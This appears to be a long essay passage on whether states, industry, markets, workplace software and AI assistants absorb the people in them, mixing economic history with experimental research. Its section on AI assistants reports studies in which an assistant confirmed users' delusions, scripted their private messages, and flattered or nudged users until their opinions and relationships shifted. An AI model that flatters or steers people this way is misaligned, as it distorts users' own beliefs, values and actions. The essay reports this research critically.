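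Deller (2017), in *Book Review*, acknowledges that scholars can object to some of Scott's historical claims. The share of people in bondage, for example, is hard to estimate from tablets that record mainly what officials cared about. The claim about grain has better support. In 2022 the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali found that societies which grew cereals tended to develop more complex hierarchies, and that fertile land by itself did not have this effect. An optimist can accept all this and still point out that later states also brought writing, law and eventually medicine, though most of the people who built the first states died thousands of years before effective medicine existed.

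### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

Engels' pause was a period in the early 19th century when British workers produced much more but earned little more. The economic historian Robert Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's industrial workers in 1845. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reported that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

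In Allen's model, which covers both periods, new machines raised the demand for capital, so owners' profits grew first. The owners saved and invested much of this income, and once they had built up enough capital to match the new technology, wages began to rise with productivity. The model explains the pause in wage growth and its end without assuming a conspiracy or a revolution.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the pause was shorter and shallower. He recalculates the growth in output per worker as 39%, and notes that other historians put the rise in real wages at 35% or 46.5%, though he sees no good reason to prefer their figures. His main point is that cotton cloth became much cheaper while the cost of living fell less. An employer might therefore have to sell more and more cloth to pay the same wage, even though that wage bought the worker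 little more bread. When Crafts measures wages against the price of what the country produced, labour's share of national income rises slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. In Allen's figures, it falls from about 60% in the late 18th century to around half by the middle of the 19th.

If Crafts is right, employers did not take a growing share from their workers, but their lives still improved very slowly. By his preferred measure, what workers could buy rose by less than 12% between 1770 and 1820. Optimists have good reason not to dismiss even that gain, because by his account population was growing so fast that real wages would have fallen by about a quarter if they had followed the pattern of earlier centuries.

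Wages don't measure living conditions. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, when the figure for England and Wales as a whole was around 40. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used military records to show that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century grew up shorter than those born just before them, which also suggests that conditions worsened. The height evidence is weaker than it looks because British soldiers were volunteers. When civilian jobs improve, taller and healthier men may stop enlisting, so the average recruit gets shorter even if the average man does not.

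### Polanyi and the Factory Acts

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi described the 19th century as a "double movement". Governments extended markets to things that nobody produces for sale, above all land and human labour. People then organised to protect themselves and their neighbours from the results. Polanyi wrote that "laissez-faire was planned; planning was not", meaning that governments had deliberately created free markets, while the counter-movement arose without any common doctrine.

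Britain's Factory Acts show how slowly a counter-movement can work.

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills may work at most 12 hours a day |
| 1819 | Cotton mills may not employ children under 9; those under 16 may work 12 hours |
| 1833 | In most textile mills, children of 9 to 12 may work 9 hours; government inspectors enforce the law |
| 1844 | Women may work 12 hours and children under 13 about half a day |
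| 1847 | Women and everyone under 18 may work 10 hours |
| 1850 | Fixed starting and finishing times stop mills from evading the limit with shifts |
| 1867 | Parliament extends the rules to most other factories and to workshops |

The first two Acts relied on local magistrates for enforcement, some of whom were friends of the mill owners, and had little effect. A child who entered a mill at 8 in 1802 was 39 when the government appointed inspectors and 53 when Parliament passed the ten-hour limit. The limit did not cover adult men, but a mill could hardly run without women and teenagers, so the men's day usually ended when theirs did.

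Workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire formed Short Time Committees to press for the ten-hour day. Few of them could vote, and they depended on allies with other motives. Richard Oastler was a Tory land agent who compared the mills to colonial slavery, Lord Ashley was an evangelical aristocrat, and John Fielden, who steered the 1847 Act through the House of Commons, owned one of the country's largest cotton firms. Some landowning members of Parliament also wanted revenge on the manufacturers, who had just helped abolish the tariffs on imported grain. Even the employers were divided. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act suited the owners of steam-powered mills because it did more harm to their water-powered rivals, which had to work long hours after a drought.

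The economist Nassau Senior warned in 1837 that a mill's whole net profit came from its last hour of work, so a ten-hour day would ruin the industry. The industry survived the law that later limited working hours, and British mills used nearly twice as much raw cotton in 1860 as in 1850. Because the law restrained every domestic competitor at once, it removed some of the pressure on each of them, and it did not let foreign rivals overwhelm Britain.

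It is harder to say how much of the improvement the law caused. Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that better machines and rising family incomes were already reducing the demand for child workers, and that the 1833 Act mainly sped up this decline. Wages had also begun to rise before most workers had a vote or a union. The Acts are therefore better evidence that people can restrain a harmful system than that such restraint was necessary for conditions to improve. Polanyi did not think counter-movements were always benign, and he counted fascism among the responses to the failure of markets.

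### Working hours since 1870

Working hours are the most direct measure of how much of a person's life an employer uses. *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005) collects estimates of the average working year in 14 industrial countries.

| Hours per year | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 3,483 | 2,841 | 2,229 | 1,547 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 1,463 |
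| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 1,878 |
| Average of 14 countries | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 1,627 |

Average working hours fell by almost half, and more than a third of the fall came between 1913 and 1929, when many countries adopted the eight-hour day. Hours have since fallen further. For 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports annual averages of about 1,340 hours in Germany, 1,520 in the United Kingdom and 1,800 in the United States.

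The series makes modern life look better than it should, for two reasons. First, it begins when working hours were near their peak. Using English court witnesses' accounts of what they had been doing at the time of a crime, Hans-Joachim Voth found that the working year lengthened considerably between 1760 and 1830, largely because people lost holidays and the custom of taking Mondays off. Second, the figures cover full-time production workers until 1938 but include part-timers from 1950. Huberman and Minns checked the effect of this change for Denmark and found a difference of only 17 hours in 1950 but 161 in 2000. Even so, most of the decline is real, since the full-time week shrank from 64 hours in 1870 to about 40 for men and 36 for women in 2000.

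Higher pay explains some of the fall in working hours. Between 1870 and 1900, a man whose wage rose by 10% worked about 1% less, or some 35 minutes a week. Votes may explain more. Huberman and Minns estimate that if Dutch turnout in 1880 had been 65%, as in France, instead of 20%, the Dutch would have worked about two hours less a week. But this estimate is statistically weak, and turnout rose sharply in Italy without any change in hours. They also credit Belgium's 1893 suffrage reform with laws that shortened the week, but in their own figures Belgian hours fell steadily for two decades before the reform and fell faster only after 1900. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses New Zealand's history to argue that Huberman and Minns nevertheless underrate what governments outside Europe could do.

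*Working Hours of the World Unite?* (Huberman, 2004) found that countries' working hours did not rise towards the longest as trade expanded before the First World War. Britain began the period with the shortest working year and Belgium with the longest, and by 1913 some continental countries were close to the British level. This is some evidence against the argument from competition, because hours should have risen if trade rewarded whichever nation used its workers hardest.

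### What modern states gave and took

Life expectancy at birth was about 32 years worldwide in 1900, according to the historian James Riley, and United Nations estimates put it at 73 in 2023. The share of children who die before the age of five has fallen from more than four in ten in 1800 to fewer than one in 25 now. The demographer Samuel Preston calculated in 1975 that rising incomes accounted for only 10 to 25% of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from advances such as vaccines, antibiotics and malaria control. Many of these could reach everyone only through a large organisation, and a vaccination campaign, like a blood bank, is a machine-like system that saves lives.

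Governments also needed healthy people. During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, British army doctors rejected so many volunteers as unfit that politicians feared for the empire. Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals in 1906 and required medical inspections of schoolchildren from 1907. The children got the meals whatever the politicians' motives, but a state that feeds children because it expects to need soldiers is treating them like machine parts that need maintenance.

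Schooling raises the same suspicion. About one adult in eight could read in 1820, and almost nine in ten can today. Yet the political scientist Agustina Paglayan has shown that many governments built mass primary schools well before their countries became democracies, and often after a civil war, when rulers wanted obedient subjects. In terms of the four degrees of absorption, such schools were meant to shape what people wanted as well as direct what they did. They were unreliable for this purpose because teaching people to read an official catechism also enabled them to read banned pamphlets.

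Conscription used people far more completely. Revolutionary France called up its unmarried young men in 1793, and other European states later built permanent systems for training each year's recruits. The armies of the First World War mobilised more than 60 million men, and about nine million of them died. This form of absorption proved reversible, since many countries gave up the draft after the Cold War. Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia have since brought the draft back.

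The worst use modern states made of their administrative powers was mass killing. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that bureaucracy helped make the murder of six million Jews possible, because it divided the work into small tasks and let officials judge themselves by how well they did each one. German railway clerks charged the SS third-class fares for deportees, with a discount for children. In the Netherlands, where the population register was unusually thorough, the Nazis and their helpers killed about three-quarters of the Jews, compared with about a quarter in France. The register was not the only reason, since France was larger and had more places to hide. Bauman's account fits the camps better than the shootings in Eastern Europe, where killers murdered perhaps two million Jews at close range and needed little paperwork. The Nazi leaders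 also wanted the killing, so the Holocaust was not a case of a system escaping its rulers' control.

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 came closer to that. Local officials exaggerated the harvest to please their superiors, the government took grain according to its inflated plans, and tens of millions of people starved. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that in 1959 more people died in the rural areas that produced more food per head, because a rigid collection system took too much from them. Scott's early tax collectors also wanted grain, but they could not take it from such a large territory.

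Optimists can fairly say that far more people now owe their lives to public health than ever died at the hands of their governments. But public health and state violence can rely on the same records. A list of everyone's name, age and address is as useful for deporting people as for vaccinating them, so people's protection depends on control over those who hold the list.

### Whether people became more individual

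*Global Increases in Individualism* (Santos, Varnum and Grossmann, 2017) examined 51 years of data from 78 countries and found that individualism had generally risen. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if large systems were turning people into identical parts, since surveys should then show people becoming more alike and more obedient. The study measured practices by household size, divorce and the share of people living alone, and values by answers about friends and family, teaching children independence, and self-expression as a national goal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World*, individualism rose by about 12% after 1960. Practices became notably more individualistic in 34 of 41 countries, and values did in 39 of 53. Values clearly became less individualistic in five countries, including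 China.

The measures of practice are poor evidence about freedom. A widow who lives alone may not have chosen to, and N-IUSSP's *The shifting landscape of family forms around the world* attributes part of the change in households to the falling number of children. Small households may also suit employers, since a single person can move for a job more easily than a large family can. The Association for Psychological Science's *Increasing Individualism in US Linked with Rise of White-Collar Jobs* describes Grossmann and Varnum's finding that growth in white-collar work came before the rise in individualism in the United States. The clerks whom Weber expected to become cogs apparently helped to make their society more individualistic, though they may have learned to value self-expression at home while following rules at work.

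Later research casts doubt on how global the trend is. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed surveys of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Support for personal freedom over obedience to the group grew in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, but was stable in Asia and Africa. The share of Australians who thought obedience was an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

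Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, concludes that wealth sometimes helps people live by the values they already had. His own evidence comes from China's provinces, where rice farming required villagers to share labour and irrigation. The link between rice farming and collectivist family life grew stronger between 1982 and 2020, as the whole country became richer. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.38, but with only about 30 provinces, the rise could be chance. If Talhelm is right, modern systems do not reliably make people individualistic, nor do they make them uniform. Differences between countries have widened under conditions that Ellul expected to erase them.

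### Late gains and the need for labour

In each case, many of the people harmed died before the benefits arrived. Central European farmers took 6,000 years to regain the height their ancestors had lost. British wages lagged behind output for about two generations, and people who died in Manchester in the 1830s did not benefit from the cheap food and clean water of the 1890s. An optimist who compares only the first and last years of a series is right about the direction of change but leaves out the people who lived in between. The delays did get much shorter, which may mean that people have become better at correcting the systems they live in. But three cases are too few to establish that, and a faster system could also do harm faster.

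The gains also came while employers and rulers needed large numbers of people. Mill workers could stop the machines, and governments that wanted mass armies had to offer something in return. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised for the world wars taxed the rich much more heavily than countries that did not, and Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918. Children, pensioners and the sick benefited too, but most of them had relatives who worked, fought or voted. Some writers on AI use the term "implicit alignment" for the tendency of a system to serve the people it depends on.

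Being needed was never enough to protect workers. Caribbean sugar planters depended entirely on enslaved workers and still worked many of them to death, because they could buy others. They took more interest in keeping mothers and infants alive after Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807, which cut off the supply of new captives. Workers gained most where employers needed them, could not cheaply replace them and could not stop them from organising. No industrial country has yet stopped needing most of its people's work, so we cannot tell from history whether the gains would have come without that need, or whether they would outlast it.

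## What markets, managed workplaces and AI assistants do to people now

Wages, heights and working hours are poor evidence of how a system changes the people in it. To study such changes more directly, researchers have put people in small markets, surveyed workplaces partly run by software, and analysed conversations with chatbots.

### Whether trading weakens moral restraint

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. The participants had watched a video of mice slowly suffocating in gas. The mice at stake were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died. When someone refused the money, the experimenters bought a mouse and looked after it. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the money.

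Other participants decided while trading. A buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and if they agreed, the mouse died. Over ten rounds, 26 of the 36 sellers (72.2%) accepted €10 or less at least once. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% were willing to trade and the average price fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). The fall in price is weak evidence of moral decline, because sellers outnumbered buyers and so had a reason to undercut one another whatever they were selling.

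Falk and Szech thought traders could share the guilt and tell themselves their own choice made no difference. In the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk describes the excuse as "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." Trading made little difference for goods without moral significance, so bargaining alone does not explain the result. The share of people who resisted throughout and never traded was 22.2% in the two-person market and 24.1% in the larger one, according to a passage from the study on the web page *Markets Tempt*.

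If Falk and Szech were right, a market could lead people to act against their own standards without being ordered to. But they had compared a single decision made alone with ten rounds of trading, so the repetition might have caused the difference. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the effect of the market from that of repetition in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), an experiment with students in Zurich. Each pair of students could share 20 Swiss francs, but then the experimenters would not donate 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In some pairs the two students bargained, and in others one student decided for both. Some pairs faced the choice once and others ten times, knowing that only one round, drawn at random, would count.

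The main experiment had 604 participants. Bartling and his colleagues asked 62 other students how most people would judge someone who took the money, and 61 expected disapproval. The table shows what share of the students making the decisions accepted 10 francs or less for themselves at least once.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without trading | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Trading | 41.8% | 74.5% |

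The increase from 41.2% to 74.5% closely matches Falk and Szech's result. But when the number of rounds was the same, trading made no significant difference. Repetition had a large effect whether or not people traded.

The counting method explains part of this increase. Someone who gives in one time in ten, at random, has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). But when the researchers used each student's median price instead of the lowest, the share was still about 57% in both ten-round groups. They suggest that students may use a generous choice in one round to excuse a selfish one in another. "Erosion" is a misleading word for this behaviour, because it did not get steadily worse from round to round.

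Bartling and colleagues do not conclude that markets have no effect on morals. With about 100 students making the decision in each group, their ten-round results are compatible with trading raising the share by as much as 17 percentage points. Each of their markets also had only two people, so they did not test what happens when many sellers compete.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested competition itself on a much larger scale. They invited independent research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally, and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to 45 of the designs. On average, competition had a small harmful effect of 0.086 standard deviations. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, the average competitor behaved less morally than about 53% of non-competitors, compared with 50% if competition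 had no effect.

The results varied greatly with the design. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the estimated variation implies that competition would improve behaviour in about three designs in ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated higher for quality gave no clear evidence of harm. This is modest support for the pessimists' claim that competition makes people give up what they value. However, small effects on individuals could matter if firms promote the people who give in to competitive pressure most readily. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

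### Fairness in fifteen societies

A lifetime of buying and selling may affect people very differently from an hour in a laboratory. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and 13 colleagues compared 2,148 people from 15 populations, ranging from Hadza foragers in Tanzania, who bought none of their food, to residents of a Missouri town, who bought all of theirs. In the simplest of the study's games, one person decided how to split a day's local wage with an anonymous partner, who had to accept the decision.

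Average offers ranged from 26% to 47% of the money, and people in more market-oriented societies generally offered more. The share of its food that a population bought accounted for 52% of the variation between the averages. People offered about 3.4 percentage points more for every 20-point increase in the share of food their community bought, after adjusting for age, education, income and other differences. The researchers argue that trade with strangers works better when people share rules of fairness, and that people gradually adopt these rules as their own motives.

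The direction of cause is uncertain, because people who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to build markets. Two societies in Papua New Guinea made fairly generous offers although they bought little of their food. Individuals also differed widely, and the full statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in their offers.

The game may also favour people who are used to markets. Henrich and his colleagues say that cash and anonymity are likely to make people apply their rules for dealing with strangers. A Hadza hunter who offers little to a stranger in the game may still share meat generously with his camp. The results are therefore better evidence that markets make people fairer to strangers than that markets make people kinder in general.

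If markets did cause this fairness, they changed what people want as well as how they behave. That would be the third degree of absorption, the shaping of wants, but here it benefits other people. It would contradict both the pessimistic view that every change of values is a loss and the optimistic view that a market merely serves the wants people bring to it.

### Workplaces that software helps to manage

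Managers decide far more of a person's day than most markets do, and software increasingly makes or supports those decisions. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, such as setting schedules, tracking location, checking the tone of calls and punishing poor performance.

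In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms used at least one such tool, and more than three-quarters reported ten or more. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, an average of 79% of managers reported at least one, compared with 40% in Japan. The OECD's count includes some very ordinary technology, such as software that collects data about workers without processing it. Only 35% of managers in the four European countries and 11% in Japan reported tools that evaluate workers, which are closer to what pessimists fear.

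About 60% of managers said the software improved their decisions, and they credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy for themselves. But nearly two-thirds of those using it had at least one concern. 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's reasoning. A manager who passes on an order that nobody can explain is working much like one of Wiener's "cogs and levers and rods", even if the software leaves more time for other tasks.

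The OECD surveyed managers, so its results cannot establish how the software affects the people they manage. Unions have surveyed workers. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* describes a survey of about 1,400 European workers and is headlined with the claim that one in three are "left in the dark". Secrecy makes it harder for workers to challenge a decision, but a survey about secrecy does not measure stress or injury.

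The evidence on stress is better. In 2023 the psychologist Daniel Ravid and several colleagues combined 94 samples, with more than 23,000 people, from research on electronic monitoring at work. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, so it accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Its correlation with performance was almost exactly zero. People viewed monitoring more positively when employers were open about it and made it less intrusive.

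The argument from competition assumes that organisations gain by using people more completely. If monitoring adds stress without improving work, however, a firm that gives it up should not fall behind. This research was about monitoring, and software that also sets the pace and assigns each task may have stronger effects on both stress and output.

Warehouses are the clearest example of such software, and the evidence on injuries there is more worrying. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, calculated from official injury records that Amazon's US warehouses had 6.6 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2022, compared with 3.2 in other warehouses. In 2024 a US Senate committee's majority staff reported that an internal Amazon team had linked a faster pace of work to more injuries. Amazon replied that a later internal review had found the analysis invalid. The comparison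 with other warehouses doesn't isolate the software's effect, since firms differ in their equipment, products and staff turnover.

Some workers gain from algorithmic management. Alex Wood and three colleagues studied people in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa who found work through online platforms. They reported in 2019 that many had considerable freedom over how they worked and did varied, complex tasks. The platforms' system of ratings and competition could also bring low pay, isolation, irregular hours and exhaustion. In a survey of about 1,000 Uber drivers in London, Thor Berger and his colleagues found that drivers were more satisfied with their lives than other London workers but also more anxious.

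People may be satisfied with a job because their wants have adapted to it, so drivers' choices are better evidence than their satisfaction. Keith Chen and three colleagues estimated how much American Uber drivers valued flexible hours from data on when they chose to work. They concluded that drivers gained more than twice as much from the arrangement as they would have from less flexible work. But an app that lets people choose when to work can still control them closely once they start, and drivers may dislike being rated by passengers or having software set their fares.

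### What people hand over to an AI assistant

Employers can require staff to follow software's instructions, but people usually choose to consult a chatbot about their private lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) investigated whether these conversations could lead people away from their own judgment and values. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values.

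They illustrate the definition with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, a view they do not really hold, which distorts a value judgment. Or it might draft a public comment that fails to express their position, which distorts an action. Losing a skill does not count by itself. A sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is more dependent on technology, but not disempowered in this sense.

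The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A conversation seldom reveals what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion, such as Claude confirming a delusion or a user asking it to settle moral questions. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000.

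About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development. In some of the severe cases, users asked the assistant for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner, then came back for the next instruction when the partner replied. Others called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for ordinary decisions.

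Actual harm is harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted and sometimes acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, about 720 in the sample. They also found signs of distorted action in 0.018%, about 270, many of which involved people who had sent a message the assistant wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but people who have taken on an assistant's values may not notice, or may notice and never return to say so.

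It is also unclear how many people these conversations involved, because the researchers examined each conversation separately. If every conversation carried the same 0.076% chance of severe potential for distorted beliefs, somebody who had three conversations a day would have about a 57% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. But the risk is probably concentrated in a small group of vulnerable people, in which case most users would never have one.

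To look for a trend, they classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. New models may have contributed, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or the same people may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The trend therefore does not establish that AI became more harmful.

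Users rated these conversations more positively than average, but gave less favourable ratings to those with signs that someone had acted against their own values or adopted the assistant's judgment as their own. People who had adopted distorted beliefs still tended to approve, and most expressed no regret. A company that trained its assistant only to maximise approval could therefore encourage some of the behaviour that worries the researchers. They also tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which answers people will like. On prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

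A critic could object that the study counts too much ordinary help as a risk. People also defer to doctors and ask friends to help them write difficult messages, and a shy person may express their feelings better with a script. The researchers accept that deference is not always harmful, but they did not compare the assistant's users with people who took their problems to a friend or a website. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the study covered only that company's assistant. The AI classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a case rated moderate by one and severe by the other would still count as a match.

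Experiments support the claim that an AI assistant can influence people's judgments and plans, but they do not establish that the influence lasts. Myra Cheng and her colleagues found in 2025 that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI model became less willing to repair the relationship. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

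### Whether people who use AI become more alike

An assistant could also influence people by giving millions of them similar suggestions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 requests with no single right answer, collecting 50 answers to each request from every model. They used a standard measure of similarity in meaning, which gives very similar texts a score close to 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

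*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that these scores need a better comparison. The original study compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. When Schaeffer's team compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from writing about the same subject, but not all of it, since the original same-request answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

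The two teams also disagree about the original study's best-known example, metaphors about time. Jiang's team had reported that these fell into two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers, a weaver in only 13.6%, and many rarer images. The river also appeared in 90.2% of a set of answers from 43 models that Jiang's team shared with them. The description of two main groups was therefore wrong, but one image was even more dominant than it suggested. Schaeffer's team also found that changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so users can avoid some of the sameness without waiting for new models.

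Neither study compared the models with people. If a thousand people were asked for a metaphor for time today, they might often choose a river too, an image the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius used in the second century. Popular culture can also become more uniform without AI. Nguyen (2026), in *Is competition always the hero?*, cites an analysis that found American chart hits became more similar between 1958 and 2016, and suggests that competition for a mass audience encourages imitation.

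Experiments on users come closer to testing absorption. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, with the largest gains among less creative writers, but these stories also resembled one another more. This is a mild form of the problem Alexander describes, because a writer who gives up the assistant to preserve variety for readers also gives up a personal advantage.

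However, similar texts do not prove that their authors think alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, and with one trained to follow instructions. Only the instruction-trained model made different authors' essays significantly more similar. Most of the effect came from text the model contributed, and the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

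Two other experiments point to deeper effects. In a 2025 study, Dhruv Agarwal and his colleagues asked 118 Indians and Americans to write about topics from their own cultures. AI suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards American styles. Qinghan Liu and colleagues had students do creative tasks with ChatGPT and then took it away. The students' gain in creativity disappeared, but their ideas remained unusually similar to one another's. The second experiment is more direct evidence of a lasting change in thinking, though it involved only 61 students.

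AI does not always reduce variety. Joshua Ashkinaze and his colleagues showed more than 800 people ideas from earlier participants, mixed with different amounts of AI-generated ideas, before asking for their own. Seeing many AI-generated ideas made the group's ideas more diverse but did not make individual ideas more creative. AI's effect on variety may depend on whether people see varied examples or all ask the same model for its most likely answer.

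### Which degrees of absorption researchers have measured

Researchers know most about direction, the second of the four degrees, in which a system decides what people do. For example, software assigns workers' shifts, and some people send messages exactly as an AI assistant wrote them. Even this evidence is limited, because the OECD counted tools rather than the decisions workers had lost, and a conversation with Claude covers only a small part of someone's life.

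Researchers know less about dependence. Sharma and colleagues recorded signs of it, such as users saying they could not get through the day without the assistant, but did not establish whether those users could manage without it. A long service outage would be a better test, because researchers could see which users turned to friends or their own judgment and which postponed every decision until the service returned.

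Changes in what people want are the hardest of the measured effects to interpret. Henrich's comparison covers lifelong habits but cannot show what caused them. Most of the experiments can show cause, but they last only hours or days. A stronger study would follow workers or users for several years, from before they started using a system until after some of them had left it. If the old preferences of those who left returned, that would mean the system had changed their behaviour more than their values.

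None of these studies tested whether people had lost a separate self. Some people told Claude that they could not think for themselves, but people in despair also say this to friends and therapists. Someone who can complain of losing their judgment also still has a point of view of their own.

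## The case for optimism

People who can still complain can also quit, vote or organise, and optimists think these responses limit absorption. Their moderate argument has four premises.

1. Large societies give people more roles to choose from.
2. People can leave a system that harms them, or protest against it.
3. Systems that mistreat people pay for it, because they need people.
4. People notice harm and redesign the institutions that cause it.
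5. Therefore absorption limits itself.

The conclusion is only that harm provokes reactions that stop it from growing indefinitely. People could still suffer a great deal, as children did in Britain's early mills. Polanyi described a 19th-century reaction of this kind, but a single case doesn't establish that every harm will provoke one.

### More roles and more memberships

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) that specialisation makes people more individual. He thought that people who all do similar work hold together because they are alike, and that their shared beliefs govern most of life. Once they specialise, they hold together because they need one another's work. A baker and a surgeon can disagree about God and still rely on each other, so each has more room for a personality of their own.

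Durkheim knew that many jobs did not fit this picture. He compared a worker who repeats the same movement without knowing its purpose to a lifeless cog, 16 years before Weber used the image. He also criticised a "forced" division of labour, in which jobs depend on inherited wealth rather than ability. But he treated both as disorders that a society could cure, and he offered little evidence that they were exceptions.

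His German contemporary Georg Simmel found another source of individuality in overlapping memberships. A medieval guild governed all of its members' work, worship and social life. In *Soziologie* (1908), Simmel argued that modern people belong to many separate circles, and that the more circles a person belongs to, the less likely anyone else is to share the same combination. Ten yes-or-no memberships allow 1,024 combinations, and 33 allow more than eight billion, about one for every person alive.

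Belonging to a unique combination of groups does not make a person free, however, and it can help advertisers or police identify them. Having more roles helps people only if they can refuse some of them. Simmel himself feared, in his 1903 essay on life in the metropolis, that technology, institutions and other human creations were growing so much faster than any one person could develop that the individual was becoming a mere cog.

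### Leaving and protesting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named two ways of refusing, exit and voice. People exit when they resign, emigrate or buy elsewhere, and they use voice when they complain, campaign or vote. The threat of exit can strengthen voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman began with Nigeria's railways, which served customers badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to demand improvement. Public money covered the railways' losses, so losing these customers hardly hurt them. Schools can decline in the same way when the most demanding parents move their children elsewhere.

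A system that does suffer when people leave may stop them from leaving instead of improving. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and the government responded by building the Berlin Wall. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, East Germans began leaving through it in large numbers. Hirschman argued in a 1993 essay that these departures encouraged those who remained to protest, and that exit and voice together brought down the government. The second premise was true in the end, but only after 28 years in which people could be killed for trying to leave.

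### The Amish as a test of exit

The Amish are a Protestant community in North America who restrict their use of technology. Most do not own cars or take electricity from the public grid. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimates that their numbers grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025, a rate that doubles the population roughly every 21 years. This growth suggests that competition has not made it impossible to stay out of modern systems.

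Few outsiders join the Amish, so their growth comes from large families and from children who stay. If each couple has six children and 85% of Amish children stay, which is close to common estimates, each generation is about two and a half times as large as the last (6 × 0.85 ÷ 2 = 2.55). With families of that size, the community could lose two-thirds of its children without shrinking.

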